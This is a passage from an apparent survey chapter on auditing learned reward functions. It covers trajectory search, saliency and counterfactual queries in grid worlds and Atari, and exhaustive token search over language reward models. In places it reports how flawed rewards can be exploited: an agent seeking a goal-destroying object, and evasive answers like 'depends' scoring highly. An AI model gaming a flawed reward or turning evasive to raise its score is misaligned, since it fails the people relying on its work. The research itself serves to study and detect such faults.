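ReQueST avoids real danger by searching inside a learned model of the environment, so it can't reveal faults in places that the model doesn't represent. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that such a model is reliable only on average over its training data. In its example, the agent that collected the data rarely took one of the actions, and the model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative. Longer trajectories can expose faults that are rewarded only later, but according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), prediction errors can accumulate over them.

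More search can produce worse plans. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that search for actions whose predicted result matches a picture of a goal. On a task that involves passing through a door between two rooms, the plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search but on only 39% after 30, even though the model predicted better and better results. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and the model's predictions distinguished working plans from failing ones hardly better than chance. These planners took every next state from the learned model, as ReQueST does at $\lambda = \infty$. A trajectory found at that setting is therefore guaranteed to agree with the model, but the real environment may behave differently.

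Tian and colleagues raised success on this task to 76% by using a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalizing plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. An auditor could apply the same check to invented trajectories, though Tian and colleagues tested it only for planning. *RENEW* (2026) instead corrects the environment model, using 1,600 preference labels to reduce its prediction errors.

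Even a realistic trajectory doesn't help if the labeller can't see what is wrong with it. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states, and warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't detect. Reddy and colleagues expect people to have difficulty judging long-term decisions, such as how to manage public transport or sequence drug treatments. Poor images can cause problems even in much simpler tasks. The contractors in the apple study were told to draw a score of 0 whenever a clip was too blurry to follow, so a danger hidden by the blur would have entered the data as neutral. Simulated users don't have this problem, and neither ReQueST's original tests nor the repair experiments measure how often a person would overlook a fault.

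As with relearning, a search can show that a reward function is wrong if the trajectory it finds can really happen, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the function is right. If a search reaches a fault from one starting point in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 independent searches will all miss it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 searches. For a fault that nobody has found, the fraction of starting points that lead to it is unknown.

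An auditor can draw a conclusion from a failed search only with an argument that the search covered everything relevant. In the corridor, value iteration checks every state, which is enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a different argument for a variant of repair that can also compare the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain. If returns are a weighted sum of known features, this variant's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. But finding those two policies is intractable for neural network rewards like the ones in their experiments, so they ran the method without this comparison.

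## What do "what if" questions reveal in games and simulated worlds?

A search returns a high-scoring trajectory, but the auditor still has to work out why it scored well. A counterfactual query instead starts from the auditor's suspicion about what the reward function responds to. In the brake-light example, an auditor can score the same moment of braking with the light on and then off. This takes almost no compute, because nobody has to train an agent or optimise a trajectory. The hard part is thinking of the right question and knowing whether the answer matters.

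### From a heat map to a hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues found "what if" questions to ask by making saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. For small pictures, they calculated the gradient of the reward for each pixel, which is how fast the reward changes as the pixel gets brighter. For larger pictures, where single pixels matter little, they made occlusion maps by blurring one patch at a time and recording how much the reward changed.

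Their first test was a grid drawn as an 11 × 11 greyscale picture. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each step. The network learned from exact reward labels on an expert agent's steps, which are better data than people's choices could provide.

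The saliency maps showed that the network responded mainly to the second picture, taken after the agent's step. An agent that reaches the goal covers it up, so to work out the reward as the game does, the network would have to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent stands there in the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut: if no goal is visible after the step, the agent must be standing on it. They made pictures by hand to test this guess.

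| Situation after the step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, still visible | 0 | About 0 |
| One goal, covered by the agent | 1 | About 1 |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, one covered by the agent | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Large negative number |

The network had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal rather than the act of reaching one. The saliency map alone could not have established this, because it showed which picture mattered but not that deleting the goal would raise the score.

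### A wrong rule that trains a good agent

Michaud and colleagues next tested the learned reward function in a world with a goal in both corners. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet agents trained on it earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, both in this world and in the original one.

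The table suggests why. Covering one of two goals leaves only one visible, so the learned reward still rises when the agent does the right thing. The rule is wrong, but in both worlds it ranks reaching a goal above wandering.

This depends on what else the world contains. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go to this object, because touching it would leave no goal visible, and its true return would be 0. In the two-goal world, the learned reward would be about 1 for destroying both goals and about 0 for reaching one. Nobody built a world with this object or trained an agent in it, but the prediction follows directly from the learned reward for the picture with no goal.

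### The score on the screen

The same researchers also trained reward networks for two Atari games, again from exact labels. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the occlusion maps showed that the network mostly responded to the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it responded most consistently to the score display.

The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step too late for this to work. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same but the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

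They then trained agents for 10 million steps on each reward, with and without the display. In both cases, the reward networks had learned with the display present. The table gives the return under the true reward.

| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
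| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, agents trained on the learned Seaquest reward lost 24% of their return, while those trained on the learned Breakout reward lost 37%. If the saliency maps predicted how well a reward trains agents, the Seaquest loss should have been the larger one. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, although that reward doesn't depend on it. The agents may have used the display themselves, or the differences may be partly chance, since there is only one figure for each condition. The Seaquest network could still train an agent that Michaud and colleagues describe as better than random, even after losing the feature it relied on most.

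### When does a change in the score matter?

They attribute this to saliency methods treating every change in output as equally important, although a large change can be harmless and a small one can alter the optimum. They call their methods conservative because the methods flag many differences that turn out to be harmless.

The corridor from the first section illustrates both cases. Suppose a lamp hangs over it, lit in some runs and dark in others, and a learned reward multiplies every true reward by ten when the lamp is lit. A "what if" question about the lamp would reveal that lighting it raises the reward for entering cell 4 from 3 to 30. But the robot can't reach the lamp, and walking to cell 4 is optimal whether the lamp is lit or not. The faulty bonus for ending a step in cell 3 is only 0.5, but it makes the robot stay there forever.

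Now suppose there is a switch for the lamp in cell 2, where the robot starts. Pressing it takes one step, but pressing it and then walking to cell 4 returns 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 under the learned reward, compared with 2.7 for walking there in the dark. The robot will therefore press the switch first, a pointless delay that lowers the true return by 0.27. The reward function and the answer to the query haven't changed, but the robot can now control the feature.

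The goal-destroying object has the same effect, since it lets the agent control how many goals are visible. A counterfactual query shows whether a feature changes the reward. To learn whether the feature also changes the optimum, an auditor has to ask how the agent could affect the feature and whether the feature raises or lowers the reward of some options more than others. The surest check is to recompute the optimum in a world where the agent can change the feature. Michaud and colleagues instead suggest building interpretability tools on distances such as EPIC that ignore harmless differences between rewards.

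### Comparing what happened with what might have happened

Making test pictures by hand is slow, and a single picture can't show how a reward function treats a plan that takes several steps. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate the comparisons automatically. A counterfactual trajectory explanation pairs two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state but continue with different actions, and gives the average reward per step for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight scores +4 and the same car swerving scores +2, which suggests the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

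There are too many possible pairs to show, so the method picks those that score well on six criteria taken from research on explanation. It rescales each criterion from 0 to 1 and takes their weighted sum. The last column shows the most informative of the 30 sets of weights that the researchers tried with their main search method.

| Criterion | What it favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward between the two stretches | 0.98 |
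| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown in length, starting time and direction of the difference | 0.58 |
| State importance | Starting points where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a higher average reward than the original | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short stretches | 0.85 |

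The name "realisticness" is misleading because the measure is based on the reward function's score. The researchers use that score as a stand-in for likelihood, reasoning that an agent trained on the reward would probably produce high-scoring behaviour. In an audit, pairs with high realisticness are interesting because they show behaviour that the reward function scores above what the agent actually did.

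The main search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. It takes each state of a recorded run as a possible starting point and builds a tree in which every branch is an action, including the option of stopping. To choose one action, it repeats four steps ten times:

1. It picks a partly explored point in the tree, balancing branches that have done well against those it has seldom tried.
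2. It adds a new action there.
3. It continues with random actions until the stretch ends, then scores the resulting pair on the six criteria.
4. It uses that score to update its estimates for all the branches that led there.

It then takes the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from the new state. Once it has done this for every starting point, it keeps the best pair.

A simpler method, deviate-and-continue, forces three departures from the recorded run. For each departure, it samples actions from the agent's policy until an action leads to a state different from the one in the recorded run. It then continues with the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step, and again keeps the best pair over all starting points.

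The tree search skips actions that the policy would almost never choose, and deviate-and-continue draws its actions from the policy. With either method, a behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the agent never discovered may therefore not appear in any pair.

Average rewards over short stretches can also mislead. Suppose the robot with the faulty corridor reward leaves cell 3 through cell 4 and earns 3 points, while in the counterfactual it stays in cell 3 for a step and earns 0.5. Comparing the two suggests that the reward function favours leaving, and a longer stay would still average 0.5 per step. But staying forever earns a discounted total of 5, so staying is optimal. Although the explanation describes the rewards accurately, the optimum depends on discounted totals, including rewards earned after the stretch ends.

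### A neural network in place of a person

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on one learned reward in one environment, a small grid representing a burning building. The agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 point for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then learned a neural network reward from 1,000 demonstrations by an agent trained on this true reward.

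No person looked at the explanations. Instead, the researchers trained another neural network on 800 pairs and measured how well it could then predict the learned reward on unseen behaviour. It received 46 hand-written features, such as how long the agent used the extinguisher. One of its tasks was to predict the average reward of each stretch, and the other was to predict the difference between the two. The test set mixed pairs from both methods with pairs made by acting at random. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, the thesis behind the paper, gives the exact correlations:

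| Source of the 800 pairs | Correlation, average reward | Correlation, difference | Seconds to make a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14.86 |
| Deviate-and-continue | 0.51 | 0.53 | 5.46 |
| Random actions | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Choosing pairs carefully helped, but a correlation of 0.60 means the predictions account for only about 36% of the variation in reward. On unseen pairs made by the same method as its training pairs, the network's correlation was at least 0.95, so most of what it learned applied to one kind of behaviour. Someone who studied only these explanations could feel sure they understood the reward function and still misjudge it for other kinds of behaviour.

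The cause of the ceiling is unclear. Wehner suggests possibilities including too few examples, features that leave out relevant details, and a reward function that gives different scores to apparently similar situations. The experiments compare the methods only with one another and with random pairs, so they don't show whether 800 pairs teach more than the same amount of unpaired behaviour.

The researchers checked whether sets of weights that emphasised a criterion produced more informative pairs. Validity had by far the strongest association with informativeness. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate associations, while sparsity's was close to zero or slightly negative. Sparsity's high weight in the best set may be due to chance, since there were only 30 sets. People might still need short examples, because they can compare only a few things at once, whereas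 a network easily handles 46 features.

The success of validity is only partly good news for an auditor, because large differences in reward are easy to learn from but may not be the ones that affect behaviour. In the A–B–G example of potential shaping, a search for large differences would pick out the steps worth 9 and −9, which have no effect on the optimal policy. The correlation used for scoring ignores constants and positive scaling, but not shaping, so a learner scores higher for predicting the numbers even where they don't change what an agent should do.

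### Inputs that can't happen

Wehner and colleagues use trajectories partly to avoid impossible examples. Editing a single state may create a situation that no sequence of actions could produce, and the network's score for it may be an artifact of extrapolation. Their counterfactuals come from running the environment, so they are always possible. However, the method needs an environment it can return to an earlier state, which is simple in a game and usually impossible on a road. *RACCER* (2023), which presents a method for explaining agents' decisions, also uses only reachable alternatives and includes a study in which people compared two agents trained on different reward functions.

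However, this restriction would have hidden the fault in the goal-seeking reward. The original grid always has exactly one goal, which is visible unless the agent is standing on it. The shortcut and the true rule therefore agree on every step that can happen there, and no feasible counterfactual could distinguish them. Michaud and colleagues exposed the difference only by deleting the goal or adding another, which no action in that grid can do.

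An impossible input can thus reveal a rule that possible inputs hide. This result is a warning, and it becomes a fault if the agent may later meet a world where the input can occur. The goal could be missing in a world with an object that destroys goals, or in a room where somebody has removed it. It is hard to think of a world where the agent would see a picture of random static. Edited inputs are better for guessing what will go wrong in a different environment, but feasible pairs are better evidence about the current one.

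### Do people learn from the comparisons?

Wehner called a user study the necessary next step and acknowledged that nobody could show a person 800 examples. No user study of counterfactual trajectory explanations for learned rewards appears to have followed. The closest evidence from human participants concerns agents trained on hand-written rewards.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, asked people to work out what simulated cars on a motorway cared about. The three cars had different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. For each car, participants watched four scenes and then judged which of two rewards mattered more to it. In the counterfactual condition, a video showed what the car did alongside what would have happened had it taken its second-best action and then driven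 as usual for a few steps. Another condition used reward decomposition, a bar chart of how much of each kind of reward the car expected from its action. The figures are the average share of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
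| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Amitai and colleagues describe either explanation alone as better than guessing. That can be true only if the questions offered more than two answers, since guessing between two rewards would score 0.5. The benefit of combining the two explanations is much clearer and appeared in both studies. It was greatest for a car rewarded for changing lanes and keeping right. Those behaviours tended to occur together, which is when watching a car is least informative.

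The combination isn't available for most learned rewards, because the bar chart requires a reward that is a sum of named parts, and a neural network reward usually isn't. An auditor would be left with the videos, which people liked more than their results justified. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, people who saw no explanation were just as satisfied, so an auditor's feeling that they understand a reward function is poor evidence that they do.

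The researchers first picked scenes where the car's options differed most in expected reward, but the car usually undid the forced action at once, so the two videos looked almost identical. They then switched to scenes where the options led to final states of very different value. Because changing a single action often makes too little difference, they suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

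Other studies of agents give mixed results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people who saw an agent act in unfamiliar states identified its behaviour correctly 36.38% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They did significantly better than people who saw two other selections of states, but only because those selections misled viewers. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes alongside alternative sequences of actions and found that the alternatives did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

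Changing the world instead of the action produced a more encouraging result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a method that generates an earlier state from which the agent would have done what the user wanted. The method significantly improved people's ability to identify what in the environment had caused a failure. It shows them the cause, which they would have to infer from a pair of trajectories. For a reward function, the equivalent would be showing the smallest change to a scene that reverses which of two behaviours scores higher.

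The evidence is mixed, and there is little of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games.

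### From explanation to correction

Wehner hoped that people would respond to explanations with new demonstrations, improving the reward function in a cycle. Merker and colleagues built such a cycle for the robot arm described earlier, but their robot names a feature instead of showing a pair of trajectories. It chooses the feature by measuring how much each one varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone taking care to avoid a laptop will keep a fairly constant distance from it, so a distance that varies widely suggests the person wasn't paying attention to it. To set the threshold for wide variation, the program simulates robots that optimise the feature and others that ignore it.

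But wide variation could mean either that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they care but were too busy keeping the mug upright. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot reports that it is uncertain about the distance and asks for demonstrations that take the distance into account. A counterfactual query to the learned reward couldn't settle this, because it could show that moving the laptop hardly changes the score but not whether the person would want it to.

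*CRED* comes closer to testing what a reward makes optimal, because its "what if" questions concern the reward itself. It samples several candidate rewards that fit a person's answers so far, computes the best trajectory under each, and asks the person to choose between the two trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. Two candidates with very different numbers but the same best trajectory give the person nothing to choose between, so the method ignores differences that don't change the best trajectory. In simulations, removing either the sampling of candidate rewards or the design of new environments reduced accuracy or slowed learning. With real users on a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods, though the difference between *CRED* and the better of the two was not statistically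 significant.

*CRED* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it easy to list candidate rewards and compute what each one favours. For a neural network reward, an auditor would first need a set of plausible alternatives, perhaps from networks trained separately on the same data, and then have to find the optimal behaviour under each one in every environment tried.

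## Which one-word answers does a language reward model rank highest?

An auditor can find the exact optimum of a language reward model if the answers are short enough, whereas an auditor of a neural network reward in a simulated world usually has to settle for an approximate one. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, emoji and fragments of code. Because the list is finite, a computer can score every possible one-token answer to a question and rank them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*.

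### Scoring every token

The researchers' main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A program scores each token in the list as the answer, running the reward model once per token. This takes about 256,000 runs for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 language models and about 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. All the answers share a prompt, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect their order. However, scores from different reward models aren't comparable. The average token scored −30.4 under one model and 16.6 under another, so the researchers compared ranks.

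The ten reward models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in its top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The table merges spellings that differ only in capitals or spaces.

| Reward model | Language model it was built on | Highest-scoring answers, in order |
|---|---|---|
| QRM | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | love, joy, potential, life |
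| Skywork v0.2 | Gemma 2, 27 billion | love, joy, happiness, life |
| Skywork | Gemma 2, 27 billion | love, life, joy, connection |
| GRM | Gemma 2, 2 billion | love, felicity, sonder, wonder |
| Skywork v0.2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | life, love, disputed, opinion |
| QRM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | love, life, happiness, freedom |
| URM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | love, life, happiness, freedom |
| GRM | Llama 3, 8 billion | love, a marker that ends the text, subjective, life |
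| GRM | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | freedom, love, life, connection |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3, 8 billion | love, happiness, life, possibility |

"Love" ranks first in eight of the ten models. Christian and colleagues emphasise how much the models differ, but the differences appear further down the rankings. One model ranks "sonder" near the top. A writer coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Another model ranks the end-of-text marker second, which amounts to giving no answer.

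The bottom of the lists varies more. For the GRM model built on Gemma, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words for rape and murder, along with "Hitler" and several slurs. For the smaller GRM model built on Llama, they are mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse", but they also include "jihadists" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues see traces of training for harmlessness in the first list and for helpfulness in the second. This explanation is doubtful, because their later work notes that the same developer trained both models on the same preference data. The order at the bottom also matters little for the optimum, since training will steer a language model away from both slurs and code fragments.

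### Asking for the best and the worst

The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They also looked up each word's emotional value in a standard list that runs from −5 to 5. For the greatest thing, more positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models the score rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. For the worst thing, more negative words scored higher. On average, the score changed more steeply among negative words than among positive ones, but this held in only five of the ten models individually.

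Christian and colleagues compare this to how people focus on merits when choosing and on faults when rejecting. They suggest that asking labellers which answer is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it changed the question given to the reward model and not the one given to labellers.

A more useful check is to add each word's score on the "best" question to its score on the "worst" question. A good answer to one should usually be a bad answer to the other, so a very high or very low total reflects something besides how well the word answers the question. The words with the highest totals include "subjective", "depends", "disputed" and "impossible", which are ways of not answering. If the same pattern held for whole answers, training could raise the reward on many questions by making a language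 model evasive.

The words with the lowest totals include names for groups of people, such as "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians" for the GRM model built on Gemma, and "Muslims", "gays" and "lesbians" for the smaller one built on Llama. A reward model should give these words low scores as answers to "the worst thing ever", but low scores on both questions suggest that it penalises any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training may be responsible, because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that labellers reject. The developers' training data are too poorly documented to confirm this, but hate-speech detectors have had the same problem for the same reason.

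The lists also suggest that the penalty extends beyond minorities. "Whites" and "Germans" are near the bottom for the Gemma-based model, and "Republicans" for the Llama-based one. None of these words is a sensible answer to either question, so a low score is harmless by itself. The penalty would be harmful if it also applied to longer answers that mention a group in passing, such as a history lesson, but a one-word test can't show whether it does.

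Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for emotional value. The effect was then significant in only two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a separate bias towards common words is therefore good only for the negative question. The KL penalty already favours what the starting model is likely to write, so such a bias would favour common words a second time, which might help explain why chatbots' answers so often sound generic.

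### Do people rank things the same way?

To compare the rankings with human judgements, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The data contained 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users among 7,530 items, combined into a single ranking with the Elo system used for chess players. The reward models scored each item's name as an answer to a similar question. Many names are longer than one word, so this test searched a fixed list rather than every token.

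The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they disagree about every pair. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and people (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means that two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, and a τ of 0.55 means about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several of the models share a developer, a base model or training data, so their higher agreement with each other is not evidence that they are right.

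People and the models ranked some answers very differently. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among people and 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" ranked about 202nd and 6,591st. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most of the models ranked it much higher.

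The website's users are an imperfect standard. They were self-selected and anonymous, and had no particular reason to answer honestly. They saw pictures, which the reward models did not. Some items had been in thousands of comparisons and others in only six. The question is also ambiguous. Someone who ranks gravity above happiness may mean that it is more important rather than better, and the high human ranks of "Gravity" and "Breathing" suggest that many users read the question this way.

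A representative sample would not remove the difficulty, because groups of people disagree. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on one of the paper's two data sets. A low correlation with any one pool of raters could therefore mean that the reward model is wrong or that it reflects other people's opinions. Comparing a reward model with raters is better for finding items that need an explanation, such as the drop of more than 6,000 places for "Black people", than for grading the model as a whole.

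### Freedom and love

"Freedom" is among the twenty highest-scoring tokens for three of the six Llama-based reward models and none of the four Gemma-based ones. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already pretrained on a vast amount of text, so the difference could come from the language model rather than from anyone's preferences.

The 2025 study only weakly supported this idea. The base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. After the researchers controlled for leaderboard positions, little of this effect remained, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.10).

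In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, varying phrases such as "ever" and "of all time". They also used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friendship").

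On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect what the models treat as good and not just a preference for certain words. Some other values failed this check. For example, Llama-based models ranked words of authority higher on both kinds of question, so those scores don't show that the models treat authority as good.

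The effect sizes for agency and communion were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, because both groups had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 words of communion and none of agency, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 of communion and 2.33 of agency.

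Using 54 questions doesn't increase the number of reward models in the sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, whereas none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and the developers used different methods. To separate the base model's influence from these other differences, the researchers examined the language models themselves and then trained new reward models under matched conditions.

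### The reward hidden in a pair of language models

The first section explained that a language model trained with a KL penalty contains its reward in the ratio of its probabilities to those of the starting model. Christian and colleagues apply the same algebra to two language models that nobody trained from each other. They ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the answer is

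$$r = \beta\,(\log q - \log p)$$

plus a constant for the prompt. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama answers it 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is log 10, or about 2.30, and the formula for the optimum gives back Llama's probability, since 0.05 × $e^{2.30}$ = 0.5.

Sorting tokens by this reward mostly turns up junk. Suppose a scrap of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama. Its implicit reward is log 10,000, or 9.21, four times that of "Freedom", though neither model would ever say it. The researchers therefore multiply the difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

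$$\text{weighted score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the code about 0.00000005. Swapping the two models only reverses the list. The weighted score shows which tokens account for the visible difference between the models, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one into the other.

To check that the score finds real differences, the researchers trained a copy of a small Gemma model to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten. Several other formulas also did this, but only one matched the weighted score when the researchers changed the prompt format, and that formula gives different lists depending on which model comes first.

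They then compared small Llama and Gemma models trained to follow instructions. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first on the Llama side, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The purely pretrained versions of the two small models also differed on agency and communion, so the difference existed before any training on human preferences.

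Some of the other high-ranking tokens are harder to interpret, because a reward model scores a token as a whole answer, while a language model produces it as only the beginning of one. "Har", for example, ranks seventh on the Llama side and is probably the start of "harmony", a word of communion. The implicit reward is therefore good evidence about "Freedom" and "Love", which are complete answers, but weaker evidence about the values of the whole model.

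### How much preference data removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same data and settings for both. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 human and synthetic comparisons from the Skywork data set, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The two models grew closer on the words that moved most. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "accuracy" fell.

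The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second data set. The gap shrank as the data grew, and removing most of it appeared to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of data set made little difference.

Two further results suggest that this figure does not hold generally. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, leaned more towards communion than Gemma's, and the gap between the Qwen models and the others remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. On the Skywork data, it did not narrow at all. A clear gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in the two GRM models, whose developers had used more than 630,000 comparisons. But the GRM training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its other leanings too.

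The experiments hold the data and the training method constant, so they are much stronger evidence of inheritance than the comparison of published models. But they used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence. The curves also come from a single question, "the greatest thing ever".

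Reward models probably inherit this leaning from their base models because few comparisons in the training data bear on whether freedom matters more than love. Where the data don't settle a question, the reward model keeps the leaning it started with. This can worry even someone who doesn't think either answer is correct, because people who choose a base model for its performance are also choosing an answer to a question about values, usually without knowing it.

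### Do the rankings carry over to longer answers?

Like value iteration in the corridor, exhaustive token search checks every option in its domain, which here is every one-token answer to a given question. If the complete ranking has no slur near the top, then no slur is among the highest-scoring one-token answers to that question.

Labellers mostly compare answers of a sentence or more, however, and people seldom ask a chatbot for a single word. The scores for most tokens are therefore off-distribution, and a reward model could rank one-word answers oddly but still judge ordinary answers well. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the patterns they found would interact with the KL penalty in training, and they did not test this by training a language model on the rewards in either study.

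A preference among single tokens may not hold for whole answers, as two studies of dialect suggest. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, applied the token search to ten reward models, comparing tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens that appeared only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average. The preference seems to reverse for whole answers. When *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gave reward models prompts in African American English, answers in mainstream English generally scored higher than answers in the same dialect as the prompt.

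The two studies used different models and texts, and the token test does not isolate the effect of dialect, because "calculate" is a poor answer to "the greatest thing ever" for reasons unrelated to dialect. Still, an auditor relying on the token ranking would have concluded that the reward models favour dialect, and would probably have been wrong about the answers people receive.

Elle also tested longer texts, with less conclusive results. Each reward model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem written in standard English and once with it written in African American English. Answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 points higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to planning problems scored 0.14 points higher when it was in African American English. But because the prompt changed while the answer stayed the same, the arbitrary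 constant in each prompt's scores may account for some or all of these differences.

The claim that base models have a lasting effect has better support, although some of it comes from trained language models rather than reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about what someone would say to a friend who had, for example, baked a terrible cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The base model appeared to have a larger lasting effect than the preference data or the training method, and most of the change happened in the first quarter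 of training. Because the answer options were short phrases, these results also provide little evidence about long answers.

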